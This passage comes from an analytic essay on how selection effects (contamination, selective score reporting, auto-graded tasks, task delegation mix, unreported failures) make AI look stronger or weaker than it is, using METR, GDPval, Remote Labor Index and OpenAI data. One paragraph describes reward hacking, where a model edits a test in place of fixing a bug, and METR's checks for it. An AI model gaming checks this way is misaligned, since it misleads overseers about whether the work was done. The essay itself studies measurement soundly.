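This makes the finding matter more for the early part of the chart than for the recent part. The longest horizon was already about an hour in March 2025, so the doublings since then lie above the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated the AIs' abilities directly, without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore have tracked ability fairly well even where its labels in minutes were misleading.

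The difficulty curve could have another flat stretch, or a steep one, beyond the 30-hour tasks where these data end. If 200-hour tasks were hardly any harder for AI than 40-hour ones, a small improvement would take its horizon from 40 hours to 200. If the curve became steep instead, large improvements would barely move the horizon. Extending the chart's trend line beyond the longest tasks assumes that neither happens.

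### Looking at how models solve easy questions

Two students with full marks may have written very different answers. One may have found a short proof, while the other tried six approaches before one worked. A teacher who read their papers could make a decent guess about which would do better on a harder exam.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether this works for AI. The researchers used old results to imitate a saturated test. They grouped models by half-year of release and treated a question as saturated if the three best models from the previous half-year had all answered it correctly. They then tried to predict how well newer models would do on the remaining, harder questions, using only transcripts in which those models had solved saturated ones. A transcript records a model's reasoning, messages and tool use.

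The best method had a language model compare pairs of transcripts, one from a newer model and one from an older model of known ability, and judge which showed more ability. Across 16 newer models in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, its average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.01 for scoring each transcript on its own and 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores.

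The paper describes this as a 5.3-fold reduction in error, but that figure is for squared error, which makes the gain look larger. On the original ability scale, the typical error fell from about 1.17 units to 0.51, a factor of 2.3. The baseline was also easy to beat because it gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, in effect assuming no progress. A baseline that assumed the usual rate of progress would probably have been more accurate, and would be a fairer test of how much the transcripts add.

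Still, the method seems to have picked up something real. Its error didn't grow as the new models moved further ahead of the older ones, while the other methods' errors did. In coding, it beat the baseline for all six closed models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, even though the researchers didn't have access to those models' reasoning. Where reasoning was available, hiding it multiplied the squared error by roughly three or more in coding, cybersecurity and science.

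The method did worst when AI changed most. In early 2025, companies released many of the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In mathematics, the squared error for five of these was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. The predictions for all five were too low, by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The method failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods tested across mathematics and science.

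The method also needs some hard questions, because it compares newer models with older ones whose ability is already known. If the older models had answered every question correctly, there would be no scale on which to place the newer ones. Reading transcripts can therefore keep a test useful for another half-year or so, but it can't replace harder tests indefinitely.

A test that a model has almost completed gives only a lower limit on its ability. That is enough to reject the claim that AI can't complete any software task that takes a person a day. But a developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards may have to show that the model can't do something, such as carry out a month-long cyberattack on its own. That requires an upper limit, which more runs of the same test can't provide.

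## Selection that can make AI look stronger than it is

A test that runs out of hard tasks hides how good the best models are, and most of the other filters so far have also made AI look weaker than it is. A filter does this if it mostly removes tasks AI does well, but it makes AI look too strong if it mostly removes tasks AI does badly. In the two-office example, staff saved their scarce licences for promising tasks, so AI scored 74 on the tasks they tried but would have averaged 60 on all the tasks.

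Public evidence about AI is selected in several ways that can make it look stronger than it is. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can grade, developers choose which scores to publish, test questions leak into training data, and people announce solved problems more readily than failed attempts.

### Tasks that a program can grade

A benchmark costs less to run if a program can mark the answers, so benchmark builders prefer tasks with clear right answers. METR designed its time-horizon tasks to be self-contained and automatically scored, and describes them as much "cleaner" than real work. Most jobs involve other people, and no program can score how well someone handled a difficult client.

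Developers also train models most effectively on this sort of task. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success, which is much easier when a program can recognize success. Newsroom America notes that this method has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up on several measures around the release of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that it may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

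Suppose a program can grade AI's work on 40 of the 100 tasks in a job. AI succeeds on 80% of those and 40% of the rest, so its score on a benchmark of gradable tasks is 80%, while its success rate across the whole job is 56%. A year later, AI succeeds on 95% of the gradable tasks and 45% of the others. The benchmark score has risen by 15 points and the success rate across the whole job by 9, so the benchmark overstates both how capable AI is at the job and how fast it is improving.

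Automatic grading can also miss some of what makes work good. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers 38% of the time, with a 95% interval from 19% to 57%. But when METR reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions by hand, none was ready for the maintainers to accept. Although the code often worked, it had too few tests of its own, poor formatting or other quality problems.

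Even if 18% of the agent's solutions were acceptable, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none in a sample of only 15. The model is also from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how often today's agents produce acceptable code. But it does show that 38% was a reasonable estimate of how often the agent could write the core of a fix, and far too high an estimate of how often it could produce an acceptable solution.

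A scoring program can also pass work that doesn't do the task. A model may change the test instead of fixing the bug, which researchers call *reward hacking*. METR uses language models and keywords to search its runs for this, and has several people check the suspicious ones. Any cases they miss will raise the measured time horizon.

Automatic grading usually makes AI look better at a whole job than it is, but on some tests it makes AI look worse, as with the wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam.

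### Tasks that call for judgment

METR has started to test work that no program can mark. The update in which Kinniment and colleagues reported the 27-hour horizon also included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

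These results are for late 2026, which makes them much better evidence of a current weakness than METR's older coding study. They also come from the organization that reported the long horizons, so a general bias against AI is unlikely to explain them.

But the models may be closer to succeeding than "none was useful" suggests. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true if METR would not want to run every competent design. METR might also not want to run most proposals by human researchers, so a fair comparison would mix their proposals with the models' and hide who wrote each one.

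The philosophical task does compare the model with people, but it has a different problem. No answer key exists for the quality of an argument, so a tester has to compare the model's scores with those of people whose judgment the tester trusts. Good philosophers disagree, so a model could lose points either for poor judgment or for favouring a different school of philosophy.

METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it can't yet estimate how quickly models are improving on them. It also can't say what share of research depends on such judgment. AI could still do most of a researcher's job if judgment tasks made up 10% of the work, but if every project began with a judgment that AI couldn't make, people would have to start each one, even if AI did the rest.

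### The scores that developers publish

When a company releases a model, it chooses which benchmark results to announce, so it can make the model look better than it is without falsifying anything.

Suppose a company's new model is exactly as good as its rival overall, but the gap between them varies from test to test, with a standard deviation of 3 points, because of chance and small differences in specialization. If the company runs ten tests and reports only the three where its model does best against the rival, the expected lead on those three is 3.2 points, compared with zero across all ten.

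We could check for this by putting all the tests on a common scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The values of C, D and α are the ones that best fit all the scores.

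To look for selective reporting, we can estimate a model's capability once from the benchmarks its developer advertises and once from the others. Suppose two benchmarks each have a difficulty of 2 and an α of 2. A model scores 73% on the advertised one, which implies a capability of 2.5, and 62% on the other, which implies 2.25. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so this developer's choice of test would raise the capability estimate by the equivalent of more than five months of progress.

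Their results show that models differ enough for the choice of benchmarks to matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimize for different things. A company that reported only the benchmarks that suit its models would make them look stronger than their overall estimates, even if every score was correct.

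This kind of check can detect that one developer has inflated its scores more than others have, but it can't detect inflation that all developers share. If all developers tuned their models equally hard for the tests they advertise, everyone's scores on those tests would go up, and the formula would rate those tests as easier. The two estimates of capability would then agree, even though all the advertised scores were inflated.

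The data are also missing about four fifths of the 6,802 possible scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, even after Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. If developers skip tests they expect their models to do badly on, the missing scores would be lower on average than the published ones.

Withholding evidence can also make AI look weaker than it is, though. Anthropic said it redacted evidence from METR's assessment of its research to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that was the reason, the redactions may have hidden some of the best examples of what its models can do. METR also says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't tell which way the redactions bias their view.

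### Questions that leak into training

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, which may include the questions and answers of published tests. Researchers call this *contamination*. A contaminated score can reflect memory instead of the skill the test is supposed to measure.

If a model has memorized a share m of the questions and can really solve a share s of such questions, its score is

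m + (1 − m) × s

A model that has memorized 20% of a test's questions and can solve 60% of the rest will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. If we know the memorized share, m, we can recover the model's real success rate, s, as (0.68 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 60%. The same formula applies to testing AI on the tasks that firms haven't handed over, but here it removes an error instead of creating one. Because developers don't publish their training data, outsiders rarely know m, but they can write new questions of the same difficulty and compare the scores.

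Mitchell (2024), in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, gives four reasons why a benchmark score can mislead: contamination, training on very similar questions, shortcuts, and tests that don't predict real performance. Mitchell's example of a shortcut is a system that seemed to recognize skin cancer in photographs but relied partly on whether the picture included a ruler, since photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one.

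Training on similar questions is harder to judge than memorization. If a model is trained on thousands of cybersecurity exercises and then solves new ones, it has learned something about cybersecurity, but its score isn't evidence about kinds of work it wasn't trained on.

This matters most when a few tasks determine a widely quoted number. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out in late 2025 that METR had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models. A developer could train on similar material and raise its model's measured horizon by getting one or two more of them right. Suppose all 14 take people two hours, each doubling of length halves the odds of success, and we estimate the horizon from these tasks alone. A model that solves 7 would have a horizon of 2 hours, and one that solves 9 would have a horizon of 3.6 hours. METR's other tasks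 would reduce the effect, and the post doesn't report that any developer has done this.

Contamination can't explain AI's success on problems that nobody had solved, because there was no solution to memorize. But some problems listed as open already had published solutions, so contamination could explain success on those.

### Solved problems and failed attempts

People usually hear about the problems AI solves but not about its failed attempts. Suppose one company gives its model 40 open problems, another gives its model 1,000, and each model solves 20. If both companies publish only the solutions, readers can't tell that one model succeeded half the time and the other only 2% of the time.

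OpenAI's mathematics release in October 2026 is unusually informative because we know how many problems the company tried. Someone who read only the 372 published results would have learned nothing about the other 91% of the problems.

The initial count of successes can also be slightly too high. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. If each manuscript contained one result, OpenAI withdrew less than 1% of the results. It also released formal versions of many of the proofs, which a computer can check line by line.

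Researchers can avoid the filter by fixing the list of problems in advance, so that the unsolved ones stay in the total. Epoch AI did this with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved research problems that its staff discuss in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*. The count of 32 resolved problems among the 100 most discussed has the same advantage, because the total includes the 68 that remain open. Unreported failures therefore can't explain that result, though the list doesn't show how many attempts each success took.

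A correct proof shows that AI can prove the theorem, however many failures came before it. But to estimate the share of problems that AI can solve, we need to count the failures too.

It also matters whether attempts are easy to check. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. When a computer can pick out the correct proof, the low success rate only adds computing time. But if an AI system proposes 300 business plans and one is good, somebody has to work out which one. Success on problems with checkable answers is therefore weaker evidence of success elsewhere than it might seem.

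### The work that OpenAI's researchers delegate

Records of real work avoid many of these filters, because nobody chose the tasks for being easy to grade. OpenAI's researchers delegate a lot of their work to coding agents, and the company estimates how often the agents succeed without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures from its November report:

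| Estimated time for a person | Unaided success in March 2026 | Unaided success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also differed widely by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

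Both the successes and the task lengths are estimates. In OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI agent classified each task's outcome, and task length was an estimate of how long a person would take. The report left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, so some of these details may have changed.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes creates a small version of Manski's problem. If a quarter of the outcomes were uncertain and agents succeeded on 46% of the rest, the success rate over all tasks could be from 35% to 60%.

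Counting only unaided successes also lowers the figures a lot. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention, so the success rate including those tasks was more than double the unaided rate. The unaided rate is the relevant one for a firm that wants to replace a worker, but successes with help also count if the firm wants to make a worker faster.

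The main difficulty is that researchers decide what to delegate, and they change their minds as agents improve. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Success if 80% of tasks are easy | Success if 20% of tasks are easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 80% | 30% | 70% | 40% |
| New agent | 90% | 45% | 81% | 54% |

If researchers come to trust the old agent and give it mostly hard tasks instead of mostly easy ones, its success rate falls from 70% to 40%, although the agent hasn't changed. If they get the new agent at the same time, the rate falls from 70% to 54%, although the new agent is better at both kinds of task. And if researchers learn to keep the hard tasks for themselves, the old agent's rate rises from 40% to 70%, although the agent hasn't improved.

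We can separate the two effects by holding the task mix fixed. With the original mix, the success rate rises from 70% to 81%, and with the later mix, it rises from 40% to 54%. The agent improved by 11 to 14 points, depending on which tasks we care about.

OpenAI's figures partly do this, because they compare tasks of similar length. But within a length band, researchers may have shifted towards the kinds of work that agents do best. The September report found notable growth in the use of agents to monitor training runs, the work with the 79% success rate. If agents' success rates stayed at 80% on one kind of task and 10% on another, increasing the first kind from 19% to 51% of all tasks would raise the overall success rate from 23% to 46%.

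Other evidence suggests that people are delegating harder work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. During the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. Most of these users were outside OpenAI, but its own researchers also delegated longer tasks. If tasks within each range of estimated lengths also got harder, agents improved by more than the figures show.

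A change in the mix could therefore have raised or lowered OpenAI's success rates. Such a change seems unlikely to explain the whole doubling, since models got much better on fixed tests during the same months. But OpenAI cautions that the figures do not isolate changes in capability.

The figures also leave out work that researchers never delegate. High-level planning was still a minimal part of agents' work in August. According to The Rundown AI, researchers OpenAI interviewed criticized agents' research judgment and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor released about two months later.

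### Do time horizons overstate what AI can do?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam used these figures to argue that the time horizons in the best-known charts of AI progress greatly overstate how long a task AI can handle in real work, because benchmarks have a selection bias towards clear-cut tasks.

Naam converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, into a METR time horizon. He compares this with the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. The converted horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. For *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress, the ratios are 111 and 114. Faisal gives Naam's internal horizons as about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

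We can roughly reproduce the OpenAI figure. Treat the two length bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints), and draw METR's kind of curve through the success rates for each month:

| Horizon from OpenAI's delegated work | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These estimates are crude because each curve has only two points, and the 80% row extrapolates from tasks of several hours down to a few minutes. Still, the table shows how much Naam's conclusion depends on the success rate he chose. The horizon hardly grew at 80%, but at 50% it grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. METR's benchmark horizon doubled every 3.6 months, so progress on real work was slower, but not dramatically so.

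The size of the gap also changes with the comparison, although the internal data are nearly the same in each case. The longest horizon METR measured was 27 hours at 50% success, about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. Naam's ratio of 33 is for 80% success. He also uses the 26.7-hour horizon projected for the best model on September 1, which gives a ratio of 133 for OpenAI.

### Objections to Naam's comparison

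Naam's post takes up three objections. One is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that isn't there, or to improve a program that is already as fast as it can be. Even a perfect agent would fail these, and they affect the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours on possible tasks, each doubling of length halves its odds of success, and some share of tasks at every length is impossible:

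| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 6.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 15% | 5.6 hours | 30 minutes |
| 19% | 5.0 hours | 6 minutes |
| 20% | 4.8 hours | None |

If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can't score above 80% overall. This could explain why the 80% horizon in OpenAI's data barely moved while the 50% horizon more than doubled, but agents may also be unreliable on short tasks that are possible. OpenAI could check by having experienced researchers try a sample of the tasks that agents failed. If the researchers also fail a fifth of them, Naam's 80% figures reflect impossible tasks as much as the agents' ability.

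Another objection is that the Epoch index may not be the right measure. Ho and colleagues found a close relationship between their capability scores and METR's horizons:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, the formula gives 3 hours, compared with METR's measured 2 hours 17 minutes. But the formula is exponential, so overestimating C by 0.2 doubles the horizon. The researchers also fitted it to models from 2025 and earlier, and its slope may be different for much stronger ones. Even so, C would have to be off by about 0.95 to produce a ratio of 33. That is nearly the whole difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a poor conversion probably explains only part of the gap.

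The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies whose data Naam used. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a ratio of 33 corresponds to 18 months of progress. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues put the ten best models within 0.2 units of each other, or about four months at the usual rate, so an 18-month lead would be a big change. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. These figures don't settle the matter, because "led" means doing most of a task under human supervision, which is a different measure from unaided success.

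The two sides also measure human time differently. METR times newcomers, so if OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the code, the same task will look shorter in OpenAI's data. If newcomers needed three times as long as insiders, OpenAI's 2.2 hours would be 6.6 hours on METR's scale, and the 12-fold gap would shrink to about fourfold.

Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a firm can hand over three days of ordinary work and expect a good result half the time. METR gives a similar warning about its own chart. But the gap could be from a few-fold to more than a hundredfold, depending on the success rate, the models and the definition of human time. The larger ratios rest on the most questionable choices.

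### Which way each filter points

Both kinds of filter affect the evidence, but we can't assume they cancel out, because they usually affect different pieces of it. Contamination, for example, doesn't make up for the tasks missing from METR's developer trial. The table shows the likely error from treating the selected cases as typical of all the tasks a claim covers.

| Filter | What goes missing or gets distorted | How AI is likely to look |
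|---|---|---|
| Looking only at work that people still do | Tasks that firms have handed over to AI | Too weak |
| Dropping questions that models answer correctly | Questions that AI finds easy | Too weak |
| Retiring solved benchmarks | Whole subjects that AI has mastered | Too weak |
| Developers withholding tasks from a trial | Tasks that AI speeds up most | Too weak |
| Having too few hard tasks in a test | Ability beyond the hardest task | Too weak |
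| Timing only the people who finish a task | Slow and failed human attempts | Too weak; counting failures raised horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis |
| Trying AI only on promising tasks | Tasks that look unsuitable for AI | Too strong |
| Using tasks that a program can grade | Work that depends on judgment, and faults that tests don't catch | Usually too strong |
| Choosing which scores to publish | Disappointing scores | Too strong |
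| Test questions leaking into training data | The difference between memory and skill | Too strong |
| Announcing successes without failures | Failed attempts | Too strong for success rates; no error about whether a given proof is correct |
| Changing which tasks people delegate | A constant mix of easy and hard tasks | Too weak if the tasks get harder, too strong if they get easier |
| Redacting evidence about AI's use inside a company | Results that might help competitors | Unclear, possibly too weak |

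## Drawing sounder conclusions about what AI cannot do

Correcting old evidence for these filters usually requires figures nobody has, such as the number of tasks firms have handed over to AI. Collecting new evidence in a way that avoids the filters is often easier.

### What one success shows, and what one failure shows

If an AI system completes a task and someone checks the result properly, AI can do that task, and later failures don't change this. A failure shows only that one system, set up one way, didn't do the task on that occasion. To show that AI can't do it, we would have to rule out every other available system and every reasonable way of setting one up.

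The check has to be rigorous enough to catch faulty work, though. In the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, agents carry out freelance projects. One project required images of a redesigned bathroom, rendered from a 3D model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. The Center also tested an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. If the human judges were right, at least 65% of the AI judge's passes were mistakes.

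One success doesn't show that a system is reliable. An agent that succeeds once in 20 tries is already dangerous if the task is a cyberattack, but useless if the task is completing a tax return.

Failures do add up, but more slowly than people might expect. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that AI can do some task, and that a capable system would succeed on 20% of its attempts. Suppose also that there is a chance b that the set-up would stop even a capable system, perhaps because it can't open one of the files. After n failures, the chance that AI can't do the task is

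1/(1 + b + (1 − b) × 0.8^n)

| Failed attempts | If the set-up is certainly fine (b = 0) | If there is a 30% chance that it blocks success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 54% |
| 10 | 90% | 73% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 77% |

In the last column, no number of reruns gets the probability above 77%. After ten failures, it makes more sense to change the set-up than to rerun the same one 40 more times.

Repeated runs still help show how much a single failure means. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results for two models on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out a program's logic without seeing its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If each model's two figures come from the same runs, Astra failed 12% of its attempts but failed only 0.8% of the tasks all four times, so about 7%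 of its failures were on tasks it never solved. For Sol, the share was 71% (31.3/44.1). A single failure therefore usually meant that Sol would fail the task again, but for Astra it was usually bad luck.

### Elicitation

Researchers use the term *elicitation* for bringing out a system's full ability. It can involve better tools, clearer instructions, a bigger budget or extra training.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of better instructions on GPT-5's performance in professional tasks such as preparing a price quote or a slide deck. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. The researchers wrote a general prompt telling it to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting. It then did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. The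 share of its PowerPoint files with bad formatting errors fell only from 86% to 64%, so the instructions fixed some of its faults but not others.

Early scores on the Remote Labor Index show how unreliable a comparison can be when nearly every attempt fails. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the 240 projects when it worked through a command line and 0.8% when it worked by clicking on a screen. Using the command line doubled its score, but only by raising the number of completed projects from two to four.

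The index's set-up also changed a lot within a year. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By mid-2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized their work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The top score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% over the same period, but the models changed too. Testing an old model in the new set-up would separate the two causes.

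Some indirect evidence suggests that better models account for much of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after the first round of improvements to the set-up. In the newest set-up, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50. The median price of the human work was $200, so using Fable 5 isn't always much cheaper than paying a person.

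Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, suggests spending about half a day trying to get an AI system to do a task before reporting that AI can't do it. That is a reasonable minimum for an everyday task, but too little for a claim that matters to public safety. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski helped build MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models re-create existing programs without seeing the source code. On its hardest programs, of roughly 100,000 lines, the best models used up to a billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and didn't finish. Adamczewski's best guess was that they would succeed with more tokens.

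A report that a model failed a task should state the budget the model was given, and preferably its scores at several smaller budgets. If the score was still rising at the full budget, the model might have succeeded with a larger one.

### Sampling from a declared population

Elicitation helps settle whether AI can do a given task. To estimate the *share* of tasks it can do, we also need to choose the tasks fairly. The best way is to write down the target population before testing, draw tasks from it at random, and keep every drawn task in the total, including those that are hard to test.

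A law firm could list every piece of work it opened in 2026 and draw a sample of 100. It would have to decide whether to measure AI's share by jobs, hours or fees, because the results can differ widely. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, an agent called Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, because it succeeded on the cheaper ones.

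The sample also has to be large enough. If AI fails all of 30 randomly drawn tasks, it could still do nearly 10% of the tasks in the population, since an AI with a 10% success rate has about a 4% chance of failing 30 in a row. As a rough rule, the upper limit on the success rate after n failures and no successes is 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 tasks.

Tasks that drop out after the sample is drawn should count as unknown. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that judges had scored only 218 of Fable 5's 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Fable 5 had passed 35 of those, or 16.1%. If it had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%, and if it had passed them all, 23.8%. The Center's current figure of 15.8% matches 38 passes out of 240, which suggests that Fable 5 later passed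 about three of the 22. That figure falls within the range, which was narrow because few results were missing.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are both meant to represent paid digital work, but in February 2026 the top score was 74% on the first and 4% on the second.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 from 44 occupations, including a public set of 220 | 240 projects in 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, a freelance marketplace |
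| Source | Experts wrote tasks based on their own work | Mostly past projects bought from freelancers |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets and slides | Videos, 3D models, designs and audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Judging | Experts compare AI and human work without labels | Three judges compare AI work with a human reference |
| First top score | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) | 2.5% (Manus, 2025) |
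| Later top score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, mid-2026) |

OpenAI started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within them, it chose the occupations that have the highest total earnings and are at least 60% digital work. It left out tasks that need physical work, personal data, special software, conversation or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Each prompt supplies the full context. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

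In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from Upwork's list of categories and removed work that needs a team, contact with the client, or time before anyone can judge the result. They also removed content writing and related categories, because AI could already do many of those projects. The second exclusion is a mild form of the model filter, since they dropped whole categories rather than individual projects that a model had solved.

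That choice explains a lot of the gap. Brand and Burnham describe GDPval's tasks as mostly research and writing, so one test concentrates on the kind of work that the other left out because AI was good at it. If a share w of digital work resembles GDPval and the rest resembles the Remote Labor Index, the overall rate in February was

74% × w + 4% × (1 − w)

This is 11% if w is 0.1, 39% if w is 0.5 and 67% if w is 0.9, and neither test measures w.

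Task length seems to explain less than one would expect from the 7- and 29-hour figures. GDPval scores fell as tasks got longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, the Center found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time people had needed increased. AI took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but it failed at jobs a professional can do quickly, such as playtesting a real-time game.

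Some failures are also worse than others. Other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost to a person's on GDPval. They rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". If a model loses on 60 of 100 tasks and 29% of those losses are unusable, it matches an expert on 40% of tasks but produces usable work on about 83%. The first failures on the Remote Labor Index were much clearer. Nearly 18% of the deliverables had corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete.

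An expert would not be expected to score 100% on GDPval, though people often read 100% as the human score on such tests. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons with experts and tied 14%, for a score of 74%. Two equally good experts with the same rate of ties would each win 43% and score 57%. Judges therefore preferred the model's work to the expert's more often than not, and its losses in the other 26% of comparisons don't mean that those tasks were beyond it.

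Adding the missing kinds of work would make the tests more representative. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval left out, typically with six reference files per task instead of one. But neither set is weighted by economic output, so combining them still wouldn't give a share of the economy. Estimates of task length also depend on who makes them. The paper puts the median GDPval task at 2.34 hours of expert time, while OpenAI puts it at 5 hours for the same public set.

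### Testing AI on the tasks that people keep

A firm that wants to know what AI could do with its own work can pick tasks at random from those nobody has tried AI on, and have AI attempt them. Its usage records contain nothing about those tasks, and it can't rely on a public benchmark.

Recall the firm whose staff try AI on 60% of tasks, where it succeeds 80% of the time. Without further evidence, its success rate over all tasks could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. Suppose the firm now draws 100 of the tasks that staff would have kept for themselves. A person does each one as usual, AI also attempts it, and a reviewer compares the results without knowing which is which. If AI succeeds on 45 of the 100, its overall success rate is about

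0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 45% = 66%

The 45% has a margin of error of about 10 points. Because it applies to only 40% of the work, the overall range is 62% to 70%. A hundred well-chosen attempts have narrowed the range from 40 points to 8, which another million usage records couldn't do.

Choosing at random which of the kept tasks AI attempts prevents workers' hunches from affecting which results we see. The results can also show why people keep tasks. If AI succeeded on 80% of the kept tasks as well as 80% of those staff gave it, then cost, rules or habit would explain the staff's choices better than AI's ability would. If it succeeded on only 5% of the kept tasks, the staff would have been right about its limits.

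Developers in METR's study withheld tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Here nobody has to give up AI or rely on it, so staff have less reason to withhold tasks. They might still leave sensitive work off the list, so it is safer to draw tasks from a record that exists before anyone decides how to do the work, such as a queue of support tickets. If the firm forbids AI from attempting some tasks, the final range widens by one percentage point for every 1% of the firm's work those tasks make up.

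Checking the AI's work is the main expense. On GDPval, experts took 109 minutes on average to review a piece of AI work for a task they hadn't graded before. At that rate, reviewing 100 tasks would take about 180 hours. That's a lot for a small firm, but a wrong decision about a whole department would cost far more.

### Following the same list

All these methods show AI's limits on a single date. To measure how fast those limits are moving, we have to decide which tasks to test next time.

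Suppose someone publishes a list of 100 things that AI can't do. Each year AI learns to do 60% of the tasks on the list, and the author replaces them with new ones:

| Years since the first list | Unsolved tasks on the refreshed list | Unsolved tasks from the original 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 40 |
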